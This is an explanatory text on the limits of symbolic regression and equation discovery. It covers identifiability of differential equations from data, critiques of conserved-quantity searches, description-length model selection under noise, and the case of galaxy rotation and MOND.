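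The study's orbits were also simpler than the original ones, because every star had the same mass and the time step was always the same. Two positions are enough to estimate where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly its star pulls on it. A context of two positions therefore couldn't work for the original systems, whose stars varied tenfold in mass. The study shows that a general-purpose transformer can represent forces precisely under the right conditions, but not that the same changes would work in the original experiment.

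The short context also builds in some physics, although less than the graph networks did. It works because the researchers already know that the next position depends only on the current position and velocity. In an unfamiliar system, they may not know how much of the past matters.

### What an auditor can conclude from a failure

The network that fits ellipses has learned a compact and correct description of its data, though it has not learned gravity. An auditor who searched only for a force formula in terms of masses and distance might find nonsense and conclude that the network relies on a patchwork of unrelated rules. A search that included the axes and direction of the ellipse might return a simple equation. A failed distillation is therefore evidence only that no formula of the kinds searched explains the output the auditor examined.

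Further tests can check some causes of failure. If the same search succeeds on an oracle, the operators and length limit probably did not cause the failure. If a readout from the frozen network predicts the quantity much better than the fine-tuned network does, fine-tuning is the likely cause. If both predict it poorly, the network may have no usable signal for it, or may encode it in a form that a linear readout can't detect. Repeating the search on new samples shows whether it finds a stable formula or a different one each time.

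If an automated scientist's claim that its network has found a particular law rests on the network alone, an auditor can reasonably reject it after these checks. The failure doesn't show that no law exists or that the network predicts poorly.

The missing law matters most when conditions change. If a passing star disturbed a planet, the ellipse fitted to the planet's past path would no longer predict where it goes, but Newton's law would still apply once the star was included. Without a formula to test in such cases, the network's past accuracy is evidence only about conditions similar to those it was tested in.

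## Can the observations single out one equation?

The laboratory with the charged beads could not choose between 1/r² and an exponential because it had measured a narrow range of distances imprecisely. More precise measurements over the same range would eventually have distinguished the two formulas. But sometimes two equations agree exactly on everything observed, and then more precision doesn't help.

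A curve whose height at position x and time t is e^(x − t) can be described as moving to the right at speed 1 or as staying in place while every part of it shrinks. Both descriptions are correct at every point and every moment. They give different predictions for a single hump, which would travel under the first description and fade in place under the second, but nobody has observed a hump, so the observations can't distinguish between them.

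### One wave and two equations

A hump of water in a shallow channel can travel a long way without changing shape. Physicists call such a wave a soliton and describe its height u by

u = (c/2)·sech²((√c/2)(x − ct − a))

Here sech² is a bell-shaped curve, a is the peak's starting position and c is the wave's speed. The peak has a height of c/2, so taller solitons move faster. With subscripts for rates of change over time and distance, this wave satisfies two very different equations:

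u_t + 6uu_x + u_xxx = 0

u_t = −c·u_x

The first is the Korteweg-de Vries (KdV) equation, a standard model of long waves in shallow water. The second is the one-way wave equation, which holds for any shape that moves to the right at speed c. Differentiating the soliton formula shows that u_xxx = c·u_x − 6uu_x at every point on the wave. Substituting this into the KdV equation gives u_t = −c·u_x, which is the one-way wave equation, so the soliton satisfies both.

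In *Data-driven discovery of partial differential equations* (2016), Rudy, Brunton and colleagues extended SINDy to equations that involve rates of change in space. They pointed out that their method would choose the wrong equation here, because it prefers fewer terms and the one-way wave equation has the fewest. *Discover governing differential equations from evolving systems* (2023) tested this with noise-free waves of speeds 5 and 1. Each wave alone gave a one-way wave equation, but with a different speed.

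Together, the two waves rule out the simpler equation, since c can't be both 5 and 1. More generally, suppose the search allows three terms:

u_t = −αu_x − βuu_x − γu_xxx

A soliton of speed c satisfies this equation if β = 6γ and α = c(1 − γ). With one wave, any value of γ fits equally well. Setting γ to 0 gives the one-way wave equation, 1 gives the KdV equation, and ½ gives a mixture of the two. With two waves of different speeds, c(1 − γ) must have the same value for both, so γ must be 1. Rudy and colleagues therefore used two solitons of different heights to identify the KdV equation.

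No better search of the first wave could have achieved this, and neither could a neural network trained on that wave alone.

Two solitons are enough to single out one equation only if the search is limited to those three terms. Every soliton of this kind, whatever its speed, also satisfies u_x² = u·u_xx + u³. If the search allows these terms too, one can add any multiple of u_x² − u·u_xx − u³ to the KdV equation without affecting the fit, however many separate solitons the data include. Two solitons do not satisfy this relation while they are colliding, so a recording of a collision would distinguish the KdV equation from these alternatives.

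A search can also make poor use of a second experiment. *Discovering PDEs from Multiple Experiments* (2021) combined data from a single soliton with data from a pair. Searched separately, the pair gave the KdV equation and the single soliton gave the one-way wave equation. When the method encouraged both data sets to share the same terms, it returned

u_t = −0.083u_x − 5.9uu_x − 0.99u_xxx

This is close to the KdV equation, but the first term is spurious. The error on data outside the training set was only about 1 percent higher than with separate searches, so a reader could easily have missed the problem.

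Heinrich, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *Rediscovering shallow water equations from experimental data*, recovered a close relative of the KdV equation from videos of real water solitons in a simple flume. Two very different methods found the same terms, which the team takes as evidence that the equation is inherent in the data. This agreement makes it unlikely that the result is a quirk of one method. However, two methods that both favor equations with few terms would also agree on the one-way wave equation if given data from only one soliton. The team also compared the equation's predictions with further experiments not used in the search, which is a better test.

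### The general rule

*Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (Scholl, Bacho and colleagues, 2022) proves a general condition for uniqueness. Let g be the list of quantities the equation may use, such as u, u_x and u_xxx, and let F be a function that satisfies F(g) = u_t throughout the data. Suppose also that the sum and difference of any two functions in the class searched are also in the class. Then F is unique if and only if no non-zero function in the class vanishes at every observed value of g.

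The proof takes two steps:

- If a different function G also fits, then F − G is a non-zero function in the class, and it vanishes on all the data.
- If some non-zero function H vanishes on all the data, then F + H is different from F and fits equally well.

For the single soliton, H is u_xxx + 6uu_x − c·u_x. To find out whether an equation is unique, one therefore looks for hidden relations among the observed quantities themselves. How much the data must rule out depends on the class:

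| Class of equations | Condition for uniqueness |
|---|---|
| Linear | Exactly when no observed quantity is a weighted sum of the others |
| Polynomial or algebraic | Exactly when no non-zero polynomial in the observed quantities is zero throughout the data |
| Analytic | Guaranteed if the observed quantities can all vary independently near at least one point |
| Continuous | Exactly when the data come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of values |

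Algebraic functions include ratios and roots of polynomials. Analytic functions, which a Taylor series describes near every point, include exponentials and sines. Real data will almost never meet the condition for continuous functions.

To check the analytic condition, Scholl and colleagues use the Jacobian, a table of how fast each quantity changes with time and with each direction in space. If it has full rank at even one point, the quantities vary independently there and the equation is unique. A wave in a channel depends only on time and position along the channel, so at most two quantities can vary independently. The test therefore can't confirm an equation that uses the three quantities u, u_x and u_xxx. If the solution u is algebraic, three or more such quantities always satisfy some polynomial relation, and no polynomial equation in them can be unique.

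The answer also depends on which quantities the researcher lists. The function (x + 2t)e^t satisfies u_t = u + 2u_x, and no other analytic equation in u and u_x fits it. At any given moment its graph is a straight line, so u_xx is zero everywhere. If the researcher also lists u_xx, any multiple of it can be added to the equation without affecting the fit. In physics, such a term often describes diffusion, which smooths out curves. A researcher can't tell from data without any curves whether diffusion is present.

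The theorem does not directly cover a search with a length limit, such as PySR's, because the sum of two short formulas may exceed the limit. If the wider class contains no rival, the short formulas contain none either. If it does contain rivals, the limit may exclude them and leave a single equation, but that equation could still be wrong. With one soliton, for example, a tight enough limit would exclude the KdV equation and keep the one-way wave equation.

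### Checking the data for hidden relations

Scholl and colleagues also wrote programs that search for hidden relations without a formula for u. The main one builds a table with a row for each measurement and a column for each quantity, then computes the table's smallest singular value. This number is zero exactly when some weighted sum of the columns, with weights not all zero, is zero. Adding columns for products such as u² and uu_x extends the search to polynomial relations.

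The program has to estimate rates of change from neighbouring measurements, and errors in these estimates can hide a relation. For e^(x − 3t), u and u_x are identical, but a simple estimate of u_x gave a smallest singular value of 10 instead of zero. To detect such cases, the program repeats the calculation with increasingly accurate estimates and checks whether the value falls rapidly towards zero. For the soliton, the value did not fall when the columns were u, u_x, u_xx and u_xxx, so the one-way wave equation is the only linear equation that fits. It did fall when the table included products of two quantities, correctly showing that other polynomial equations also fit.

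Those tests used noise-free data. In *Robust Identifiability for Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok (2024) added noise and calculated how far it could shift the singular values. Their version can return "unique", "not unique" or no verdict. In tests with u and u_x, it recognised unique linear equations until the noise level reached 10⁻¹, but it recognised non-unique ones only up to about 10⁻⁵. The Jacobian version worked up to about 10⁻⁶ for unique equations and 10⁻⁹ for non-unique ones.

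The difference arises because a hidden relation shows up as a value of exactly zero, and very little noise is enough to change that value. As noise increases, the first verdict an auditor loses is therefore the warning that an equation is not unique. The thresholds also depend on constants that the user may have to estimate from the same noisy data.

*Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* proves a theorem about symbolic networks, a family that includes equation-learners, assuming that the network can express a law that fits. As the measurements become complete and free of noise, the learned equations approach a law that fits perfectly and has the smallest possible penalty on its parameters. If several laws tie, different subsequences of the learned equations can approach different laws. The theorem guarantees that the equations approach the true law only if that law is identifiable.

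The paper tested this on the curve e^(x − t), which satisfies u_t = a₁u + a₂u_x whenever a₁ + a₂ = −1. The program returned −0.982u − 0.016u_x, which describes a curve that almost purely fades. The data fit fading and travelling equally well. The penalty, which is the sum of the parameters' absolute values, does not separate them either, because these two coefficients contribute 1 for pure fading, pure travelling and every blend in between. For the identifiable equation u_t = u + 2u_x, the program returned 1.006u + 2.116u_x − 0.005u_x² − 0.535, which has the right main terms and two terms that do not belong.

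### Motion that covers too little ground

Any conserved quantity relates the variables to one another, so different equations can fit the same motion. Take a weight on a spring with acceleration −x, released from rest at x = 1. If v is its velocity, x² + v² equals 1 throughout the motion, so an acceleration of −x(x² + v²) fits exactly as well. But if the weight is released from rest at x = 2, the second equation predicts an initial acceleration four times too large.

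A recording of the second swing would eliminate that rival, but not

acceleration = −x + (x² + v² − 1)(x² + v² − 4)

The added product is zero on both swings. With each new swing, the rival equations must be longer to fit the data, but no finite number of swings rules them all out.

Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025) proved in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* that the same problem affects every analytic system with an analytic conserved quantity. Planetary orbits are an example, because a planet's angular momentum stays constant. Even a perfect record of the planet's position and velocity over one orbit can't single out Newton's law among analytic equations.

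Chaotic systems are easier to identify because their paths keep reaching new states. The path of the Lorenz system settles onto a set of dimension about 2.06 in three-dimensional space. Shumaylov and colleagues proved that this set is too large for a non-zero analytic function to vanish on all of it, so a single path determines the equations if it is recorded perfectly and forever. Tan and colleagues' distilled Lorenz equations lacked this guarantee because they came from a finite recording and from coordinates learned by the network.

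The paper's subtitle, *Discovery Requires Chaos*, is too strong. The paper gives a system that spirals steadily to rest, and a single spiral is enough to identify its analytic equation. But other regular motion can fit more than one equation. Many benchmarks for equation discovery consist mostly of chaotic systems, so good scores on them may overstate how well a method would do on a machine designed to avoid chaos. For regular systems, knowing a conservation law in advance can narrow the candidates to one equation by excluding those that break the law.

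Hidden relations are also common in networks where most things do not affect each other. In a linear system, each variable changes at a rate equal to a weighted sum of the variables. One path is enough to identify almost every such system, by a well-known theorem. Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus showed in *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) that one path is no longer enough for almost every system when many of the weights are exactly zero, as they are in gene networks.

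Suppose nothing influences two of the genes, so their activities, x₁ and x₂, stay fixed at 2 and 3. Then 3x₁ − 2x₂ is always zero, and we can add any multiple of it to the equation for a third gene without changing its fit to the data, so the data can't show which of the two genes drives the third.

For large random systems with n variables, Casolo and colleagues found a sharp threshold. If the share of zero weights is clearly above 1 − ln(n)/n, the system is almost certainly unidentifiable from any single path. With 1,222 genes, the threshold is an average of about seven influences per gene, but a reference network for the bacterium *E. coli* with that many genes has only about one.

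The team then ran SINDy and a neural network on simulated systems and kept only the models that reproduced the observed path well. These models still tended to get more of the connections wrong as the systems became sparser. The exception was SINDy on some small, very sparse systems, where it did better because it pushes weights to zero. The theory assumes that researchers can only observe the system. If they can choose the starting state and run the system repeatedly, they can identify any linear system of this kind.

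### What a network leaves open

Distilling only one part of a network adds another source of ambiguity, because the rest of the network can compensate for changes in that part. In a graph neural network, the node function can undo any invertible linear mixing of the message components, so two equally good networks can yield messages of (2Δx + Δy)/r³ and (Δx − 3Δy)/r³ for the same force. A reader who took the first formula literally might think the force is stronger in one direction than another.

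Summing the messages generally limits this freedom to linear changes and added constants. If a network cubed each component of its messages, the node function would receive e₁³ + e₂³ and could not recover e₁ + e₂ from it.

Hidden coordinates have no comparable restriction. Suppose a network compresses its measurements into one positive number z, and distillation gives dz/dt = −z. Another network could store the same information as w = 1/z or as w = ln z. The corresponding equations are

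dw/dt = w  and  dw/dt = −1

The first network appears to have learned exponential decay, the second exponential growth and the third a steady fall. If each network also learns to convert its hidden number back into measurements, all three make identical predictions.

Short equations in hidden coordinates can be misleading. Near any state where a system is not at rest, there are coordinates in which one variable increases at a constant rate and the others do not change. A team that chose coordinates only to shorten the equation could end up with this trivial one, and the conversion between the coordinates and the measurements would then contain all the physics. The usual complexity score leaves out this conversion because it counts only the equation.

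Some features are the same in any smooth coordinates, including the number of rest states, the period of a repeating cycle and the long-run rate at which nearby paths separate. An auditor can compare these with the real system, but can interpret individual terms only if the hidden variables are tied to something measurable. Casolo and colleagues note that when researchers observe only part of a system's state, identification is generally impossible without strong assumptions about how the observations depend on that state.

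### Conservation laws without physics?

An early dispute in the field was about how much physics a search was given in advance. In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, Schmidt and Lipson (2009) searched recordings of moving objects, including pendulums, for quantities that stay constant. They reported that their program had discovered Hamiltonians, which give a system's total energy, and other laws without any prior knowledge of physics. They later argued in *Symbolic Regression of Implicit Equations* that conserved quantities offer more insight than a formula that only predicts a pendulum's next position.

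A search like this needs a carefully designed score, because the number 5 also stays constant. Schmidt and Lipson's score compared two ratios for a pair of variables x and y. One was dx/dy, the ratio of their rates of change in the data. The other came from the candidate formula f and was (δf/δy) ÷ (δf/δx), where

δf/δx = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y)(dy/dx)

δf/δy = ∂f/∂y + (∂f/∂x)(dx/dy)

Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, noticed that multiplying the first line by dx/dy gives the second. The ratio from any formula is therefore dx/dy, so every candidate gets the same perfect score. Schmidt and Lipson had done the calculation for the energy of a double pendulum and took the match as confirmation, but any other function would have matched too.

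This proof applies to the published score for systems with more than two variables. Since the program did find sensible laws, Hillar and Sommer inferred that it had probably used a different score, with ordinary partial derivatives in place of δf/δx and δf/δy. If x is a position and y its velocity, a formula then scores well when

(dy/dt)(∂f/∂y) + y(∂f/∂x) = 0

Hamilton's equations ensure that the energy of a simple mechanical system satisfies this condition, so Hillar and Sommer concluded that the score had mechanics built into it. With the opposite sign, the condition becomes Newton's second law for certain systems. A Lagrangian is another function from which physicists derive motion. The condition fails for the double pendulum's Lagrangian, which Schmidt and Lipson had not found.

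The objection is weaker for a system with one position and one velocity. There the condition only requires f to stay constant over time, and applying it requires no knowledge of mechanics except that y is the velocity. With several positions, the condition is stricter than conservation, because the changes have to cancel within a single position-velocity pair. Energy passes this test, but angular momentum generally fails it even though many systems conserve it, so the score does favour a particular kind of physics.

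Even the repaired score can't single out the energy E. If E stays constant, so do E² and e^E, and all three satisfy the condition. Hillar and Sommer suggest that the program may have returned E itself because it limited the length of formulas.

*Science* declined to publish their critique as a technical comment. A genetic programming bibliography lists a 2009 version, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, and refers readers to a rebuttal by Schmidt from the same year.

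Hillar and Sommer proposed writing Hamilton's equations explicitly into the score. On Schmidt and Lipson's recording of an oscillator, the new score was highest for ½v² + 3x², which has the correct form for the energy, while the original score was flat. The new method needs more physics than Schmidt and Lipson said they had used, but readers can see what that physics is.

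## Is the shortest accurate equation likely to be true?

When several equations fit the same data, researchers usually keep a short one. This preference may explain why a program reports a pendulum's energy rather than the energy squared, which is just as constant. Noise makes such choices far more common, because slightly different equations can then fit about equally well. Researchers need a rule for how much an extra term must improve accuracy to be worth keeping, and some reason to think the rule favours true equations.

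### Fit and length in the same units

One such rule comes from information theory. Suppose someone wants to send a table of measurements to a colleague. They can send every number, or they can send a formula and then only the amounts by which the measurements miss it. The description length is the size of the second message. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, divides it into three parts:

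description length = misfit + cost of the symbols + cost of the constants

The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The misfit is minus the logarithm of the probability of the measurements if the formula is true. With normally distributed noise of known size, an error as large as the typical noise adds half a nat, and an error twice as large adds two. The symbols add the number of nodes in the formula times the logarithm of the number of different symbols. For example, a + bx + √x has eight nodes and five different symbols, counting a and b as one kind, so its symbols add 8 × ln 5, or 12.9 nats. A fitted constant adds more if the data determine it precisely, because the message then needs more digits.

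In the laboratory with the charged beads, the candidates for the twenty measurements between distances 1 and 1.2 were 1/r² and 6.23·e^(−1.83r). The symbols take about 8 nats to encode in either case, but the exponential's two fitted constants add about 10 more, so 1/r² has the shorter description. 1/r² is the right answer, but the measurements contributed little to its selection, because the two formulas never differ by more than half the typical error over this range. Even if the exponential were the true law, its advantage in fit would average at most 2.5 nats, and 1/r² would usually still come out ahead. This is an example of spurious parsimony, in which a short equation wins because of noise, a narrow range or the choice of operators, whatever the true law is.

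Description lengths also correspond to probabilities. If one formula's description is d nats shorter than another's, it is e^d times as probable, so a difference of 2.3 nats means odds of ten to one. By Bayes' rule, a formula's probability depends on its prior, which is how plausible it was before the data were considered, and on how well it predicted the data. The description length of a formula's symbols determines its prior.

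### The case for short formulas

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, point out that long formulas vastly outnumber short ones. Someone who considered every formula equally plausible beforehand would therefore be almost certain that the law is long. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so nearly all long formulas must get very little each. However, the probabilities only have to fall eventually as formulas get longer. The shortest formula need not be the most probable, and the argument doesn't determine how fast the probabilities should fall.

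The penalty for constants has a firmer basis. A formula with many adjustable constants can match almost any data with the right values, but most values would fit badly. Bayes' rule averages the fit over all the values that were plausible beforehand, so a good fit that depends on fine tuning counts for less.

With enough data, the true formula will have the shortest description, provided that the search includes it and the analysis describes the noise correctly. This is because a wrong formula's total misfit grows in proportion to the number of measurements, while the length needed to write the formula stays fixed.

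Rules without such a basis can fail badly. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo generated data from a constant, 31, plus noise, and ran PySR with its default settings on 12 combinations of sample size and noise level. It returned a complicated formula every time. A constant is the simplest formula on PySR's list, so the selection rule has nothing simpler to score it against. An automated scientist that relied on this default would report a relationship even where none exists. The Bayesian machine scientist, a program that Guimerà and Sales-Pardo helped develop, identified the constant every time.

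Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, compared several rules for choosing a formula, using seven known formulas as tests. For each one, they generated 100 noisy points and 100 altered formulas that fitted those points better than the true formula. Description length and the Bayesian information criterion, a simpler score that penalizes formulas only for their number of constants, were the most likely to pick the true formula, though neither was best on every test. The task was easier than a real search because the true formula was always among the candidates and most of the rules were given the exact noise level.

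### How much noise hides the truth

For a finite dataset, enough noise will defeat any rule. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, found two regimes. At low noise, the true formula has the shortest description. At high noise, a trivial formula such as a constant has a shorter one, and no method can recover the truth from the data alone. The approximate threshold is

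s = √(VN / (2D + (k − 1) ln N))

where s is the standard deviation of the noise, V is the variance of the true function over the range measured, N is the number of data points, D is the extra description length of the true formula compared with the trivial one, before any constants or data, and k is the number of constants in the true formula.

The threshold comes from comparing the lengths of two messages, one that describes the data with a constant and one that uses the true formula. A constant misses all the variation in the true function, so its errors have a variance of s² + V instead of s². Encoding these larger errors takes about NV/(2s²) extra nats over N points. Stating the true formula takes D more nats than stating the constant, plus ½ ln N for each constant beyond the first. Setting the two extra lengths equal gives the threshold formula above.

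For example, if V = 1, D = 5 and k = 3, the threshold is about 2.3 with 100 points and about 4.3 with 400 points. Since the true function's standard deviation is 1, the search can in principle tolerate noise more than twice as large as the signal.

But the threshold is an upper bound, because it accounts for only one rival, and some other formula may overtake the true formula at a lower noise level. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues tested one formula on 40 datasets of 100 points at each noise level. Rivals began to overtake it in some datasets at a noise level of about 0.6, and in nearly all of them above 2. Trivial formulas dominated only above about 3.

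"No method" also needs qualifying. A physicist might derive the right formula from theory or guess it. Theoretical knowledge would amount to a better prior, which reduces D and raises the threshold. But above the threshold, the measurements alone give no reason to choose the true formula over the trivial one.

When noise is very high, the constant predicts new measurements almost as well as the true formula, because noise causes nearly all the error in both cases. Good predictions therefore don't show that a formula is true. Predictions were noticeably worse than they could have been only near the threshold, where several quite different formulas had similar description lengths.

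Some noise can help a search find the exact law. Guimerà, Cohrs and colleagues (2026), in *Causal discovery from Bayesian symbolic regression*, simulated two variables that change over time, with noise added as random kicks at each step. With small kicks, the first variable stayed in a narrow range, and the search found only an approximation to its law. Kicks ten times larger pushed it through a wider range, and the search recovered the law exactly. When the kicks were ten times larger still, the search could no longer do so.

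When measurements are noisy, a plausible but false formula can have a shorter description than the true one. Martín, Yasin and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining dark matter halo profiles with symbolic regression*, simulated 150 galaxy clusters whose density at distance r from the centre followed a standard formula, a/(r(b + r)²). With measurement errors of 1 or 5 percent, the true formula ranked first among all formulas of up to nine nodes. With errors between 20 and 60 percent, a range that includes current surveys, c/(r²(r + 1)) had a shorter description because it has one constant per cluster instead of two. Both densities fall as 1/r³ far from the centre, where the simulated measurements were most precise, but near the centre the true density rises as 1/r and the other as 1/r². The true formula stayed in the top ten at every noise level.

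Real data on the expansion of the universe give a similar result. The standard equation relates the expansion rate to redshift, z, which measures how much light has stretched on its way to us. If matter makes up a third of the universe's energy, the square of the expansion rate, relative to today's, is 2/3 + (1 + z)³/3. Desmond reports that, for data on 1,590 supernovae, (1 + z)^(1 + z) has a description 4.9 nats shorter than the standard equation. The series for both formulas begin 1 + z + z², so they nearly agree at small z, but at z = 2 they give 9.7 and 27. A second dataset, based on the ages of galaxies, favoured a third formula, (1 + z)². At least one of the formulas favoured by the two datasets must be wrong, since there is only one expansion history.

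### Gravity in galaxies

The outer parts of galaxies rotate faster than the gravity of their visible matter can explain. The usual explanation is dark matter. A rival theory, Modified Newtonian Dynamics or MOND, changes the laws of gravity or motion at very low accelerations. One test of MOND is the radial acceleration relation, which compares the acceleration observed in a galaxy with the acceleration that its visible matter should produce. MOND requires the two to be equal when they are large, but when they are small, the observed acceleration should be proportional to the square root of the acceleration expected from visible matter. The theory doesn't specify the curve in between, so its supporters have proposed several formulas.

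Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023), in *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, compared these formulas with every short alternative, using 2,696 data points from 147 galaxies. Their method, exhaustive symbolic regression, generates every formula that a given set of operators allows up to a maximum length, fits the constants and ranks the results by description length. A maximum of nine nodes gave 22.4 million formulas. Unlike an evolutionary search, this method can't miss a formula within its limits. But the computation it needs grows exponentially with formula length, and Desmond puts the practical maximum at about ten nodes.

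Let x be the acceleration due to visible matter, in units of 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. The formula with the shortest description was

observed acceleration = 0.84(|x − 0.02|^0.38 + x)

It beat the best of the standard MOND formulas by 56 nats, which corresponds to odds of more than 10²⁴ to one.

The team then checked this apparently overwhelming evidence against MOND by testing whether the search would have found a MOND formula if MOND were true. They created mock data from two MOND formulas, using the same values of x and measurement uncertainties as the real data. The first mock dataset used the formula x/(1 − e^(−√(x/1.127))). The second used a formula called "Simple", plus a correction for the pull of surrounding galaxies. To reduce the effect of chance, the team averaged over ten versions of each dataset. The table shows how many nats longer each formula's description was than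 that of the best formula found.

| Formula | Real data | First mock | Second mock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential MOND formula | 57.9 | 6.3 (true formula) | 53.2 |
| Simple MOND formula | 55.8 | 23.7 | 50.4 |
| Simple with surrounding galaxies | 157.2 | 145.0 | 129.8 (true formula) |

The search didn't return the true formula in either case. In the first mock, 15 formulas had shorter descriptions than the true one. In the second, the true formula fitted almost as well as the winner but needed 59 nodes, and its symbols took 140 nats to encode, compared with 14.5 for the winner's. The two standard formulas trailed the winner by nearly as much in the second mock, where MOND was true, as they did in the real data, so their large gaps in the real data are weak evidence against MOND.

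The winning equation in the first mock was 0.009 + 0.63x + √x. It agrees with the true formula to within 0.1 percent at x = 0.1 and x = 1, but is about a quarter too low at x = 65, the upper end of the data. At higher accelerations it approaches 0.63x, whereas the true formula approaches x. Someone who took this equation literally would conclude that Newton's law fails at high accelerations, even though the formula used to generate the data reduces to Newton's law there.

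The best-scoring equation on the real data has a strange kink where |x − 0.02| reaches zero. There it gives an observed acceleration of 0.84x, less than the visible matter alone should produce. Desmond and colleagues attribute the kink to the limit of nine nodes, because a kink is the shortest way to make a curve change direction sharply. They conclude that the data can neither establish nor rule out MOND.

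They also warn that more points with the same range and precision would not move the true formula to the top of the ranking for the first mock, because the top-ranked formula fits slightly better. They recommend measuring a wider range of accelerations instead. Their warning seems to contradict the guarantee for large datasets, probably because their treatment of measurement errors is approximate and the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

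Newer work has not settled the question. Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, selected 48 galaxies with regular motion from the same database and kept 14 for testing. Five candidate formulas, including two from MOND, predicted the test galaxies with typical errors of 28 to 31 percent, and the differences between them were smaller than the uncertainty. A simple law did clearly outperform a flexible network. A curve based on the combined acceleration from gas and stars was typically off by a factor of 1.35 on the test galaxies, while the network, which received the two contributions separately, was off by a factor of about 4.5.

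Observations over a wider range of accelerations have made the relation harder to interpret. *MIGHTEE-HI* (2025) measured galaxies mostly at low accelerations, and these galaxies alone favoured a different value of MOND's acceleration constant from the combined data. Desmond and colleagues had suggested using galaxy clusters to reach higher accelerations. But clusters follow a separate relation with a constant about 17 times larger, according to measurements summarised in *The Radial Acceleration Relation in Galaxies and Clusters* (2026), so simply adding them to the galaxy data could mix two different curves. *Strong-lensing tests of angular structure in the radial acceleration relation* (2026) still describes the relation's physical origin as unsettled.

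### Short in which language?

The length of a formula depends on the symbols available to write it. If the permitted operators include the tangent, tan x has two nodes and its symbols take 1.4 nats to encode. If they include only sine, cosine and division, it must be written as sin x/cos x, which has five nodes and takes 6.9 nats. Writing the same function this way lowers its probability relative to other formulas by a factor of 256.

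The choice of variables can reverse which of two curves has the simpler equation. In ordinary coordinates, a horizontal line is y = 3 and the upper half of a circle is y = √(9 − x²). In polar coordinates, where r is the distance from the circle's centre and φ is the angle, the circle is r = 3 and the line is r = 3/sin φ.

The symbols of the exponential MOND formula take 16.1 nats to encode in the language that Desmond and colleagues chose for the galaxy analysis. If they had added the whole formula to their list of operators as M(x, g), where g is the acceleration constant, it would have three nodes and take only 3.3 nats, since this version of description length counts the symbols a formula uses but not the size of the permitted list. In the first mock, the true formula would move from 6.3 nats behind the winner to 6.5 nats ahead of it. With the real data it would still be about 45 nats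 behind. M would be a short name for a more complicated calculation, as the exponential function already is, though adding M may look like cheating.

People also measure complexity in different ways. In its survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression, *Are you sure?* (2026) describes an early version of description length for polynomials that counts constants but not individual symbols. The Bayesian machine scientist bases its prior on how often each operator appears in a collection of published formulas. Desmond gives the example of sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) and sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)). They contain the same symbols and therefore count as equally complex, but physicists often add waves together and almost never take the sine of a sine.

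A prior can account for such habits by learning which combinations of operators are common. Desmond tried this on inflation, a proposed burst of rapid expansion in the early universe, using only three observed quantities to find how the energy of a field φ depends on the field's value. The best formula by description length alone was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))). With a prior trained on published theories of inflation, the best formula was instead a·φ^(b/φ) or a(b + (log φ)²), depending on the permitted operators. These look more like physics, but with so little data the prior largely determined the result, and a prior based on existing theories tends to favour formulas that resemble those theories.

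The choice of operators, variables and priors matters less with enough informative data, because the extra length from translating a formula from one language into another is fixed while the evidence grows. When the leading formulas are only a few nats apart, this choice can decide which one ranks first. An auditor can check whether it does by repeating the ranking with reasonable alternatives.

### A clean fit to noisy data

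Distillation can make the evidence for a formula look much stronger than it is, because a network's outputs form a smooth surface even if its training data were very noisy. In the earlier example, the threshold for 100 points was 2.3, so if the measurement noise is 3, the data can't identify the true formula. Suppose a team trains a network on the data anyway, generates 5,000 outputs and finds a short formula that typically misses those outputs by 0.05. With N = 5,000, the threshold formula gives about 13.6, so an error of 0.05 seems negligible.

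The calculation is relevant to what the network computes, but not to the law behind the measurements. All 5,000 outputs come from a network trained on the same 100 measurements, so they add no evidence about nature. If the measurements had contained different random errors, the network would have learned a somewhat different smooth curve, and the search might have found a different formula that fit it just as closely.

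Ibata and colleagues demonstrated a related problem using their galaxy data. They kept the real values for gas and stars but replaced the observed accelerations with values from a known law. Without noise, the slopes of the trained network's surface showed exactly how the law combined gas and stars. With scatter of about 30 percent, as in the real data, the method could no longer confirm that combination, because the slopes needed to identify it reflected the smoothness built into the network.

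Noise also made their method, a form of distillation, less successful on standard test equations. It recovered all 120 equations from noise-free data, but only 54 to 62, depending on how it selected formulas, when the noise was 10 percent of the signal's standard deviation.

Smoothing is still useful because many real laws are smooth, and a network that favors smooth functions can average out some of the noise and make the search for a formula easier. But researchers should use the network only to help propose formulas. To judge whether a formula is true, they should calculate its description length on the original measurements, using the actual number of measurements and their actual noise. They can also train new networks on resampled data and check whether they get the same formula.

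### Reporting several formulas

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo say that real datasets often have many quite different formulas with similar description lengths. They propose that researchers report an ensemble of formulas with their probabilities instead of relying on a single top-ranked formula. The Bayesian machine scientist builds this ensemble by sampling formulas in proportion to their probability. Researchers can average the sampled formulas' predictions, and the spread among them shows how uncertain the prediction is.

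Researchers can also use an ensemble to answer questions that no single formula settles. In the simulation of two variables with random kicks, Guimerà and colleagues counted how often each variable appeared in the sampled formulas. At the two highest noise levels, no method could have learned the exact laws, but the counts still correctly showed that the first variable influenced the second but not the reverse.

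On the first mock galaxy dataset, an ensemble would have shown that the winning formula was far from certain, since the four leading formulas had probabilities of 56, 28, 8 and 3.5 percent. But the true formula had a probability of only about 0.1 percent. The top two formulas, with a combined probability of 84 percent, both wrongly predict that the observed acceleration levels off at a small constant as the visible matter's pull approaches zero, whereas in the true formula it falls to zero.

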